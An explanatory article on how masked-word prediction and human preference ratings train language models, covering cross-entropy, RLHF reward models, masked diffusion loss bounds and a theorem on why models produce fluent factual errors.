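# Masked-word prediction and human rating as training signals for language models

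## What a masked word and a human rating each tell a model

A language model is a program that, given part of a passage, assigns a probability to each candidate for the missing part. Developers build it by adjusting its parameters, which are millions or billions of internal settings, until those probabilities score well on some measure, called the training signal. Much of what current systems can do comes from two such signals. The first comes from existing text. Developers hide a word, have the model assign a probability to each possible word, and adjust the model according to how much probability it gave the original. The second comes from people, who compare things a model has written and pick the one they prefer.

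Developers first train a model on prediction, in a long stage called pretraining, which produces a base model that has learned only to predict text. Human ratings come in afterwards, during a group of shorter stages called post-training. The rating stage can take very little computing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which set the pattern for chat assistants, reports that pretraining its largest model took 3,640 units of computing and the rating-based run on top of it took 60, which is under 2 per cent as much. Post-training has since taken a growing share of the computing, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) by Lambert, a researcher who has trained several openly published models, though much of the growth comes from newer methods that use no human ratings.

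Neither signal directly measures whether a sentence is true. Prediction rewards matching the text that exists, and rating rewards being liked.

### Tokens and hidden words

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed list. BERT, a model Google released in 2018, has a list of 30,000 tokens. Common words are on the list whole, while rarer ones are split into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less". BERT's prediction for one position in a text is therefore a set of 30,000 probabilities that add up to 1.

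Masked prediction means training a model to restore hidden tokens from the visible text on both sides. It is based on the cloze test, which Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953 to measure how readable a passage is by deleting words and asking readers to fill them in. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, turned the test into a training method for a neural network. They wanted a model that could use the text on both sides of a word at once. Hiding words makes this possible, because otherwise information about each word would leak back to its own position through the network's layers, and the model could copy the answer.

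In BERT's masked-word training, the software picks 15 per cent of the token positions in each passage at random. It replaces the token with a special blank marker at 80 per cent of those positions, swaps in a random token at 10 per cent, and leaves the token unchanged at the remaining 10 per cent. The BERT paper gives the example "my dog is hairy" with the last word selected. The input usually becomes "my dog is" followed by a blank, occasionally becomes "my dog is apple", and occasionally stays the same, but the correct answer is always "hairy".

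The blank marker never appears when people use the model, so a model trained only on blanks would be used on a kind of text it had never trained on. Training therefore also replaces some of the chosen words with random ones, such as "apple", and leaves others unchanged. With this mixture, nothing in the input marks which visible words are genuine and which the model will have to predict, so it has to infer from the surrounding text what belongs at every position. The random swaps affect only 1.5 per cent of all tokens, and Devlin and colleagues judged that this did not seem to hurt the model.

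The score for each guess is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that was there. Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is ___." Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.5, Canberra 0.4, and everything else 0.1 between them. If the text says Canberra, the loss is

−ln(0.4) ≈ 0.92

If the model had given Canberra a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been 0.11; at 0.01, it would have been 4.6. The loss is much higher when the model is confidently wrong than when it is unsure. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. The upward push on Canberra is proportional to the missing 0.6, and the downward push on each other token is proportional to the probability it was given, which was 0.5 for Sydney and little for the rest.

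The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the original token, so a near miss doesn't lower it. A model that put its other 0.6 on "banana" would get the same loss of 0.92 as one that put it on "Sydney", although most people would call "Sydney" the more intelligent mistake.

### When only the left side is visible

Most chat assistants are first trained on next-token prediction, where the model predicts each token from only the preceding ones, rather than on BERT's masked-word prediction. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook by Xiao and Zhu (2026), treats next-token prediction as a special case of masked prediction in which the model predicts the token at every position with that token and everything to its right hidden. The loss is the same cross-entropy.

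Masked prediction and next-token prediction differ when the Australian sentence continues past the blank, as in "The capital of Australia is ___, a city founded as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne." A model trained on masked prediction can use the words after the blank, which nearly rule out Sydney. A next-token model must assign its probabilities using only the text up to "is". When the blank is at the end of a text, the two tasks are the same, so one example can serve for both here.

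Next-token prediction provides more training signal per page because the model predicts every token, whereas BERT's recipe has it predict about 15 per cent of them. It also gives the model an obvious way to write, by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. Masked prediction has no built-in order for writing. Xiao and Zhu also point out that a masked model predicts each hidden token separately. If "early" and "worm" are both hidden in "The early bird catches the worm", the model guesses each word without taking into account what the other turns out to be.

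Masked-word prediction trains encoders, which turn text into numerical representations for tasks such as search or classification and do not normally generate text. It also trains masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks over several steps. Next-token prediction trains the base models behind most chat assistants. A finding from an encoder experiment therefore applies to assistants only to the extent that it still holds when the model cannot see the words after the one it is predicting.

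A base model is not yet a good assistant. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might respond by asking for the capital of Germany and then of Italy. This is a good prediction, because quiz questions often appear in lists of similar questions. It is useless to a person who wants to know the capital of France, but the cross-entropy loss doesn't measure usefulness.

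### From a choice to a changed model

A human rating is a person's score for one output or choice between two. Developers mostly train on choices and rankings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Others copied the version of RLHF that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a next-token model, into InstructGPT.

The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations, still using next-token prediction but on hand-picked text. Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, and each pair records which of two outputs the contractor preferred.

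Having a person read every output that a model produces during training would cost too much, so the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on human ratings to predict which output people would prefer. They started with a language model and replaced its final layer with one that produces a single number, the reward, for a prompt and its answer.

A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these numbers to people's choices. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is e raised to the power of the reward r, the formula becomes

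P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

which is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give 50 per cent. A gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, a gap of 2 gives 88, and a gap of 3 gives 95. Only the gap matters: add 100 to every reward and all the predictions stay put.

Training the reward model closely resembles training the language model. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice, which is again cross-entropy, but with two possible answers instead of 30,000.

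Someone asks an assistant for the capital of Australia, and a rater compares two answers. One is "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The other is "I think it's Canberra, but you may want to check." The rater doesn't know the capital, can't look it up, and finds the Sydney answer clearer and more useful. If enough raters lean this way on similar pairs, the reward model will learn to score the confident answer higher. If the gap between the two scores is 1, the model predicts that a rater will prefer the Sydney answer 73 per cent of the time. The loss is 0.31 when a rater does choose it. When a rater chooses Canberra instead, the loss is 1.31, and training on that choice shrinks the gap a little.

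A 73 per cent chance of picking Sydney is a fairly close call for this kind of data. Two raters who each had that chance, independently, would agree about 61 per cent of the time, whereas the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73 per cent of the time.

Raters do not necessarily prefer confident answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Depending on the raters and their instructions, training on ratings could teach a model to say firmly that Sydney is the capital of Australia, or to hedge when it correctly says Canberra.

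In the last stage, the language model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Human judgment reaches the language model only through the reward model, which imitates it imperfectly. On comparisons by contractors whose choices it had not trained on, the reward model picked the preferred output about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers also added a penalty for drifting away from the model they had trained on demonstrations. The strength of that penalty helps set the optimisation pressure, which is how far training pushes a model from its starting point towards high reward. Too much pressure causes other problems.

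The final InstructGPT models learned from both signals together. Training on reward alone had made the model worse at some standard language tasks, so the researchers mixed ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text into the last stage.

RLHF is now only one part of post-training, and no longer the most fashionable. Lambert describes current recipes as fine-tuning on example answers, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, often over many rounds. In his account, preference training mostly shapes style and aspects of quality that are hard to write down as rules, and it improves ability to a lesser extent.

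### How the signals differ

Masked-word prediction compares the model's probabilities with a token that a person once wrote. A rating is usually relative, because it compares one model output with another. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives. If both outputs give the same wrong answer, the rater still picks one, perhaps for its tone, and the reward model learns from that choice.

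Cross-entropy scores each token separately, while a rater judges a whole response. A long answer with nine true sentences and one false one gets a single judgment, and the reward model has to infer from many such cases what the raters were reacting to. But comparisons include examples of what not to write, which plain prediction does not provide.

Masked-word prediction provides far more training signal than human rating. BERT trained on 3.3 billion words, about 800 million from books and the rest from Wikipedia, and no one had to label any of them. Devlin and colleagues give a batch size of 128,000 tokens, so predicting 15 per cent of them yields roughly 19,000 graded guesses per training step, and the run had a million steps. Each answer picks out one token from 30,000 and can convey up to about 15 bits of information, while a rater's choice between two outputs conveys one bit at most.

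A ranking in InstructGPT carries more information than a single choice between two outputs, but less than the number of pairs suggests. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairs, and much of the information in those pairs overlaps. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and treated them as independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Leaving ties aside, nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits. Even if all 33,000 rankings had covered nine outputs, the full record of the contractors' preferences would fit into 80 kilobytes.

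A small amount of rating data can change a model a lot because the reward model and the assistant both begin as pretrained language models. The ratings mainly have to select among things the base model can already produce, rather than teach it English or geography. Lambert defends roughly this view for light post-training, but thinks it fails for the compute-heavy kind that frontier models now get. Preference datasets have also grown. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs. Collecting ratings from people still costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which is one reason many teams now have another AI system do the rating. The share of the leading assistants' preference data that comes from people is not public.

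The two signals also differ in whose standard the model learns. In prediction, the standard belongs to whoever wrote the text. For web pages, that means millions of people, none of whom were thinking about language models. For InstructGPT, it belonged to a few dozen contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and usually only one of them labelled a given comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the standard was also their own, since they wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. A small group with written instructions can apply a deliberate standard, which the many people writing web pages cannot, but it can also pass its own quirks on to every user.

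Both signals reflect truth only indirectly. Suppose the page with the Australian sentence had wrongly named Sydney as the capital, so that "Sydney" was the hidden word. The loss would have been −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69, lower than the loss for the correct city, and training would have pushed the model further towards Sydney. The loss calculation doesn't take into account which city is actually the capital. Prediction favours true statements to the extent that people write them more often than the false ones that could fill the same spot, as they probably do for most capitals.

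How well a rating reflects truth depends on what the rater knows and what the developers ask for. OpenAI's instructions defined truthfulness, and the researchers generally told contractors to skip items that required expertise they lacked. But they also told contractors labelling the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness. For the final evaluation, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they describe as what they really cared about. The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those used to evaluate the finished system.

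Unlike the loss on a masked word, a human rating can reflect a fact-check. A rater can look up the capital of Australia, find that it is Canberra, and mark down a confident wrong answer even if thousands of web pages repeat it. Checking takes time on every comparison, though, and many questions have no answer that is so easy to look up. Where a program can check answers, as in mathematics, developers increasingly reward correct answers directly instead of using raters.

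## What masked prediction teaches, in theory

Suppose the sentence "The capital of Australia is ___" appears in a great many passages that are otherwise identical. In 60 per cent of them the writer filled the blank with Canberra, and in 40 per cent with Sydney. If a model gives Canberra a probability of q and Sydney the rest, its average loss over those passages is

average loss = −0.6 ln(q) − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

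The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q). It is zero where 0.4q = 0.6(1 − q), which is at q = 0.6, negative below that point and positive above it. The best prediction is therefore 0.6 for Canberra and 0.4 for Sydney, with an average loss of 0.67. A model that gave Canberra 0.9 would be closer to the truth but have a higher average loss, 0.98. If the percentages were reversed, the best prediction would be 0.6 for Sydney and 0.4 for Canberra.

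The result is the same with 30,000 options instead of two. The average loss is always the entropy of the text plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The entropy measures how much the writers' choices vary, and no model can reduce it. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers' frequencies, and it is zero only when they match. In the example, the entropy is 0.67 and the overconfident model's divergence adds 0.31. Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, show that whichever tokens are visible, the masked-prediction loss is lowest when the model's probabilities for each hidden token equal its frequencies in that context.

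Next-token prediction has the same kind of optimum, but its context is only the text to the left. For both methods, the optimum matches how often each word appears in that particular context, rather than across everything written about Australia. Canberra might fill the blank 99 per cent of the time in passages that read like an encyclopaedia, while Sydney might fill it more often than not in passages that list common misconceptions. A perfect predictor would match both frequencies, so the city it favoured would depend on the kind of page it seemed to be completing.

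### Filling several blanks at once

Even a masked model that had reached this optimum would write badly if it filled several blanks at once. Suppose a sentence ends in two blanks, which half of all writers fill with "New York" and half with "Los Angeles". The correct prediction is an even split between "New" and "Los" for the first blank, and between "York" and "Angeles" for the second. If software draws a word for each blank separately, all four combinations are equally likely, so half the outputs are "New Angeles" or "Los York".

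The mixtures can even be more likely than the real answers. *ParallelBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that fill several blanks at once, gives the example of "New City" as a blend of "New York" and "Mexico City". If writers choose equally often between New York, New Orleans, Mexico City and Kansas City, "New" has a probability of 0.5 in the first blank and "City" has a probability of 0.5 in the second. A model that fills the blanks independently will produce "New City" 25 per cent of the time and each of the four real choices only 12.5 per cent of the time.

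More training of the same kind wouldn't help, because every individual prediction in these examples is already correct. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that even exact probabilities for each blank usually multiply to the wrong probability for the combination. The loss scores each hidden token separately, so it doesn't penalize bad pairings. *Edit-Based Refinement for Parallel Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the mixtures can appear even when every training text is valid.

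Filling one blank at a time fixes this problem. The software randomly chooses "New" or "Los" for the first blank according to the model's probabilities, puts it into the text, and runs the model again. If it chose "New", a well-trained model then gives "York" nearly all the probability. This is slower, since a passage of 500 tokens needs 500 runs of the model instead of one or a few.

Torroba Hennigen and Kim measured how much the independence assumption worsens BERT's predictions. They hid two tokens in each of 1,000 examples and computed the perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 is as bad as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. When the hidden tokens were neighbours and the smaller BERT model predicted them independently, its perplexity on one dataset was 75. When they built a joint distribution over the pair from the same model's predictions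 for one blank at a time, the perplexity fell to 22. For two tokens chosen from anywhere in the sentence, it fell only from 19 to 13, because such tokens depend on each other less than neighbours do.

### Predictions that contradict each other

A masked model can fill two blanks with "New York" by drawing "New" first and then "York", or the reverse. In any collection of text, both orders give the phrase the same frequency, because it occurs a fixed number of times. A trained network may give the phrase a different probability in each order.

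*CONTESTS* (2024), a framework for testing whether a model's probabilities are consistent, illustrates inconsistency with two-word sentences in which each word is yes or no. A model might give the second word a 0.9 chance of being yes, and the first word a 0.9 chance of being yes when the second is. Multiplying these gives "yes yes" a probability of 0.81. The same model might also give the first word a 0.1 chance of being yes, and the second a 0.1 chance when the first is, which gives "yes yes" a probability of 0.01. No single distribution over sentences fits all four predictions.

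*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) uses a counting argument to explain why this can happen. A distribution over the four yes-or-no sentences has three free numbers, since the four probabilities must add up to 1. A next-token model supplies exactly three: the chance that the first word is yes, and the chances that the second is yes after a yes and after a no. A masked model that predicts either word from the other supplies four. For a passage of L tokens from a realistic vocabulary, a masked model supplies roughly L times as many numbers as a distribution needs, even if it only ever hides one token, and nothing in its design forces them to be consistent. A next-token model's probabilities can't conflict in this way, even before training, though they can still be wrong.

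Young and colleagues measured how large the contradictions are in practice. They took phrases such as "Brown cats" at the start of a sentence about common pets and built sets of four: brown cats, brown dogs, white cats and white dogs. A model's predictions imply how much more likely "Brown cats" is than "White dogs", and a consistent model would give the same answer whether the colour or the animal is changed first. The researchers used this rule to calculate each of the model's probabilities from the other seven. Over 7,431 such sets, the calculated value typically differed from the one RoBERTa (a better-trained relative of BERT) gave by a factor of about 2.2, and some calculated probabilities were above 1. The researchers admit that how they chose phrases was somewhat unprincipled, so the exact factor should not be given much weight.

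The contradictions also affect answers. Young and colleagues tested UL2-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model trained partly on masked prediction, on multiple-choice exam questions. The model gave the same answers different probabilities when they masked different parts of the question. On subjects where it did reasonably well, two maskings of the same question led it to pick different answers 14 per cent of the time on average. The wording of the question stayed the same, so this is a separate problem from a chatbot changing its answer when a user rewords the question.

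All of this is compatible with the result about the optimum. If a masked model matched the text's frequencies in every context, its predictions would agree because they would all come from one distribution. *CONTESTS* notes that a masked model fitted only by counting short word sequences stays consistent. Contradictions in RoBERTa or UL2 are therefore evidence that real training stops short of the optimum, leaving errors that are inconsistent across contexts. Torroba Hennigen and Kim found that making BERT's predictions agree improved them in some tests and made them slightly worse in others. In one test, it lowered the perplexity for a single hidden token from 11.2 to 10.8.

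### Training at every masking rate

Masked diffusion turns blank-filling into a way of writing whole texts, with a loss that bounds the probability of the text. LLaDA, the 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch, follows the standard recipe. For each training passage, the software draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. It adds up the cross-entropy losses on the hidden tokens and divides the sum by t. The average of this quantity is never less than minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text:

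−ln p(text) ≤ average over t and masks of (1/t) × Σ −ln p(hidden token | visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens. Here p(text) is the probability that the model would write exactly this text if it started from nothing but blanks and filled them one at a time in random order. Pushing down the right-hand side during training pushes down a ceiling on −ln p(text).

*Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Arriola and colleagues, 2024) derives a simplified version of this loss from the more general mathematics of diffusion. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as BERT's loss averaged over all masking rates. Dividing by t compensates for lightly masked passages having fewer hidden tokens to score.

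A text of only two tokens, "New York", is enough to show why that division is the right one. There are three ways to hide something:

| Hidden | Predictions scored | Chance at rate t | Chance divided by t | Average over all t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tokens | "New" from nothing, "York" from nothing | t² | t | 1/2 |
| "New" only | "New" given "York" | t(1 − t) | 1 − t | 1/2 |
| "York" only | "York" given "New" | t(1 − t) | 1 − t | 1/2 |

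Every prediction ends up with a weight of one half, so the loss can be regrouped as

½ [−ln p(New) − ln p(York | New)] + ½ [−ln p(York) − ln p(New | York)]

The first bracket is the loss for writing the phrase from left to right, and the second is the loss for writing it from right to left. Without the division by t, predictions made with both tokens hidden would have a weight of 1/3 and those made with one token visible would have a weight of 1/6, so the total would no longer split into the losses for the two orders. BERT's fixed masking rate of 15 per cent is even further from equal weights. It hides both tokens only about 2 per cent of the time, so BERT gets very little training in predicting a token when neither is visible.

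The regrouping works for texts of any length. The tokens in a passage of length L can be predicted one by one in L! possible orders (L × (L − 1) × … × 1), and the masked diffusion loss equals the average loss over all of these orders. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) gives a short derivation. A masked diffusion model is therefore mathematically equivalent to a next-token model trained to predict the "next" token in every possible order. Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, also showed that the ideal prediction depends only on the visible tokens, not on the masking rate. As in ordinary masked prediction, the target is how often each token occurs in that context.

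The loss is an upper bound rather than the exact figure because of the contradictions described above. Suppose a model gives "New York" a probability of 0.5 when it writes from left to right and 0.3 when it writes from right to left. If it picks one of the two orders by tossing a coin, it writes "New York" 40 per cent of the time, so the exact loss is −ln(0.4), or 0.92. The training loss averages the two logarithms, which gives 0.95. This average is never lower than the exact loss. The two are equal only if every order gives the text the same probability, and the gap widens as the orders disagree more.

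Masked diffusion fixes how the software chooses the order for filling in the blanks, so the model defines one proper distribution over texts even if the network's predictions don't agree with each other. A model that reveals several tokens in one step still fills them in independently and can produce "New Angeles", which is why these models usually fill in only some of the blanks at each step.

### An exact probability for the text

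The bound has been the standard measure of how well masked diffusion models fit text, but besides being loose, it applies to a model that fills blanks in random order. Hardly anyone uses random order with the large models, because it gives worse text. LLaDA, for instance, usually starts with the blanks where its predictions are most confident.

Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, found that a text's exact probability is easy to compute when a fixed rule chooses the order in which blanks are filled. In principle, the probability of a text of L tokens is a sum over more than L! ways of filling it in. But if the rule always picks the same position given the same visible tokens, only one of those ways can produce a given text, and the rest contribute zero. The software finds that one by replaying the process on the known text. The rule picks a position, and the software records the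 model's probability for the true token there, reveals the token, and repeats until no blanks remain. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the text's exact log-probability, and computing it requires no retraining.

In the "New York" example, a left-to-right rule gives an exact loss of 0.69, well below the bound of 0.95, while a right-to-left rule gives 1.20, which is above it. The exact loss can therefore be higher or lower than the bound, depending on the prediction order.

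Masked diffusion looked better than before with the token orders that Turok and colleagues tried. Earlier work had estimated that these models need about 16 times as much computing as next-token models to reach the same loss. Turok and colleagues rescored the same trained models and got a factor of about 9, so more than a third of the reported gap came from the measuring method. They revealed one token at a time from left to right, the order closest to next-token prediction, and the largest models had about a billion parameters. The factor of 9 may not carry over directly to much larger models that write in other orders.

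They also used exact probabilities to pick LLaDA's answers on six multiple-choice tests. Average accuracy rose from 54.3 per cent with the bound to 56.8 per cent with confidence-first order and 58.5 per cent with left-to-right order. Left-to-right order gave the best results on five of the six tests, even though LLaDA was trained to fill blanks in every order.

The method doesn't cover rules that choose positions partly at random, or samplers that mask tokens they have already filled in. When a rule reveals several tokens per step, the result is exact for what the model will actually write, including mismatched combinations such as "New Angeles".

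### Learning from examples in the prompt

Next-token models such as GPT-3 became known for in-context learning, which means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing the parameters. In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied whether this ability depends on next-token prediction. They used an idealised setting and found no advantage over masked prediction in the bounds they could prove.

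In their set-up, a model trains on T tasks, each with N examples consisting of an input and an answer. In the masked version of training, the model predicts each answer from all the other examples of the task. In the left-to-right version, it predicts each answer from only the examples that came before. Both versions use the same kind of network. The trained model then has to answer a question from a new task after seeing k examples. The theorem concerns its excess risk, which is how much worse its expected loss is than that of the best model of the same kind:

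excess risk ≤ C × (T^(−1/s) + N^(−1/d) + k^(−1/d) + 1/N)

C is a constant, s measures how varied the tasks are, and d is the number of dimensions of an example. The same expression holds for both kinds of training. Because of the k term, more pretraining can't make up for too few examples in the prompt, at least within this bound. The rates are slow. If d is 10, halving the k term takes 1,024 times as many examples.

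Two upper bounds of the same form do not prove that the two methods perform equally well, because the true errors could lie far below the bounds and differ from each other, and the constants could differ too. The analysis also assumes that training finds the lowest possible training loss, that the examples are independent, and that their order carries no information. The last two assumptions suit a list of input-output pairs much better than prose. The masked version hides one answer at a time, which is not how BERT or LLaDA trained. The theorem weakens the claim that in-context learning requires left-to-right prediction in principle, but it gives little reason to expect a particular masked model to learn in context as well as a particular next-token model.

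### Infinite data and real data

Most of the results above describe a model at its optimum. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* that, with unlimited capacity, masked diffusion, left-to-right prediction and prediction in any other order all have the same lowest possible loss, the entropy of the text. Nie and colleagues rely on a related property to argue that masked diffusion should scale well, and they state in a footnote that recovering the true distribution requires infinite data, a large enough network and optimal training.

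Real training meets none of these conditions, and methods with the same optimum can perform very differently during training. Hong and colleagues trained one model from left to right, others in a fixed scrambled order, and another in constantly changing orders. The left-to-right model learned much faster. The models with a fixed scrambled order ended up about as poor as the one with changing orders, which suggests that the number of orders was not the main difficulty. The researchers' explanation is that words depend mostly on their neighbours, and a scrambled order often hides those neighbours when the model needs them. This result doesn't follow from the theorem about the shared optimum, which applies equally to a language in which distant words matter most.

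The example with Canberra and Sydney assumed many identical passages, so that there was a frequency to match. In a real collection, almost every passage longer than a sentence or so occurs only once. On that data alone, the lowest loss would come from giving the original word in each position a probability of 1, which amounts to memorising the collection. To be useful, a model has to treat different passages as similar and apply what it learned from some to others. Its predictions in new contexts depend on which passages it treats as similar, and that depends on the network, the training procedure and the particular texts, none of which the formula for the optimum describes.

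## Why a good predictor of text makes fluent errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, was born in autumn. Each answer is a fluent error, a well-formed and plausible but false statement, which most researchers call a hallucination.

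Some fluent errors repeat falsehoods in the training text, but that probably isn't why a model gives three different birthdays for the same person. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model should make errors of this kind even if every sentence it trained on was true. A model that exactly matched the distribution of true text would make none, but matching it would take a prohibitive amount of text. The theorem covers models trained on a large but finite collection.

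### Turning a text generator into a fact-checker

The proof begins by using the language model to sort plausible statements on some subject into valid and false ones. Half the test items are valid statements, picked in proportion to how often they appear in the training text, and half are false statements picked uniformly at random. If E of the plausible statements are false, the sorter accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. The sorting error is the share of test items that the sorter gets wrong.

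Kalai and colleagues show that for any base model and any error-free training text,

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − calibration gap

The rate of generated errors is the chance that the model writes a false statement. V is the number of valid statements. The calibration gap is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff of 1/E and the share of the training text that does.

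Suppose the subject is one person's birthday, the text gives no clue to it, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the sorter rejects them all, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the sorting error is 0.5. The calibration gap is zero because no date is above the cutoff. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 per cent. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

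The formula follows from what happens when the sorter wrongly accepts a false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the sorter accepts it only if the model gave it a probability above 1/E. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generated errors as to the sorting error.

The sorter can also wrongly reject true statements. If the true statements below the cutoff make up 30 per cent of the training text, rejecting them adds 15 percentage points to the sorting error. If the calibration gap is zero, 30 per cent of the model's output must also fall below the cutoff. Very little of that output can be true, because each true statement below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/E, and all of them together at most V/E. The rest of the 30 per cent is false. The model gives obscure statements the right total probability but does not separate the true ones from the false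 ones.

### Why training closes the calibration gap

Suppose 70 per cent of the training text lies above the cutoff but only 60 per cent of the model's output does. We can adjust the model by multiplying every probability above the cutoff by a number s, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to s is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10, so a small increase in s lowers the loss. The slope at s = 1 is zero only when the two shares match. If a network is flexible enough to make this adjustment and training gets it close to a minimum of the loss, the gap between the two shares should be small.

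This standard is easy to meet. It concerns a single cutoff, whereas the usual measures of calibration check many levels of confidence, and a model that gave every statement the same probability would pass without distinguishing true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model was less so. Those questions had only four possible answers, so the measurements are indirect evidence about the gap in the theorem.

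Poor calibration doesn't prevent errors either. If a model always answered "7 March" to the birthday question and that date was wrong, its calibration gap would be 1 and the guaranteed minimum would fall to zero, but the model would still be wrong every time.

### Birthdays and other facts without a pattern

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts by supposing that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list and independently of all the others. The training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes says that the answer is unknown. For N training examples, the following holds with at least 99 per cent probability:

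rate of generated errors ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap

E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 counts the valid responses to each question, the right date and "I don't know". The singleton rate, s, is the share of training examples whose question no other example answers.

The singleton rate, s, estimates how much the model has never seen. If you remove one example at random from the collection, the chance that no remaining example answers the same question is exactly s. A new example from the same source is in nearly the same position, so if s is 20 per cent, about 20 per cent of new examples will concern birthdays that the text never gave. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

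The formula gives these figures for a singleton rate of 20 per cent and perfect calibration. The last column comes from a companion result, in which Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model and give an upper bound on its errors.

| Training examples | Minimum error rate for any calibrated model | Ceiling for the constructed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
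| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The formula guarantees a minimum error rate of about 8 per cent for a million examples, and no minimum below about 330,000. The minimum disappears because the term with √N, which allows for an unlucky sample, is large when N is small. It doesn't follow that models trained on less text make fewer errors.

The constructed model memorises every birthday in the text, including those that appear once, and guesses every date with equal probability for everyone else, so it makes errors only about people whose birthdays are missing from the text. The singleton rate counts examples rather than people. If 80 of 100 examples give Einstein's birthday and the other 20 each give a different person's, the rate is 20 per cent, although 20 of the 21 people appear only once.

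A model can learn capital cities because they appear in the text again and again, and it can learn spelling because it follows patterns. But the wrong kind of model can fail even on a learnable pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities in both cases. If the two openings are equally common and these are the only endings, it will be wrong half the time, however much text it trains on.

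### Which models the theorem covers

The theorem applies only to models that give a probability to every whole response, as next-token and masked diffusion models do. Kalai and colleagues do not discuss masked diffusion, but their proof does not depend on generating text from left to right. A plain masked encoder such as BERT gives separate and sometimes contradictory predictions for hidden tokens, so it has no single rate of generated errors for the theorem to bound, except on questions whose whole answer is one hidden token.

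The argument for a small calibration gap is less direct for masked diffusion. Its training loss is only an upper bound on the loss the slope calculation applies to. Its software also often fills in several blanks at once, or fills them in a different order from the random one used in training. A next-token model has a similar problem if its software always picks the most probable token, because its output then no longer follows the probabilities that training calibrated.

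A system can also escape the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but its output matches ordinary text very poorly, so its calibration gap is large. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

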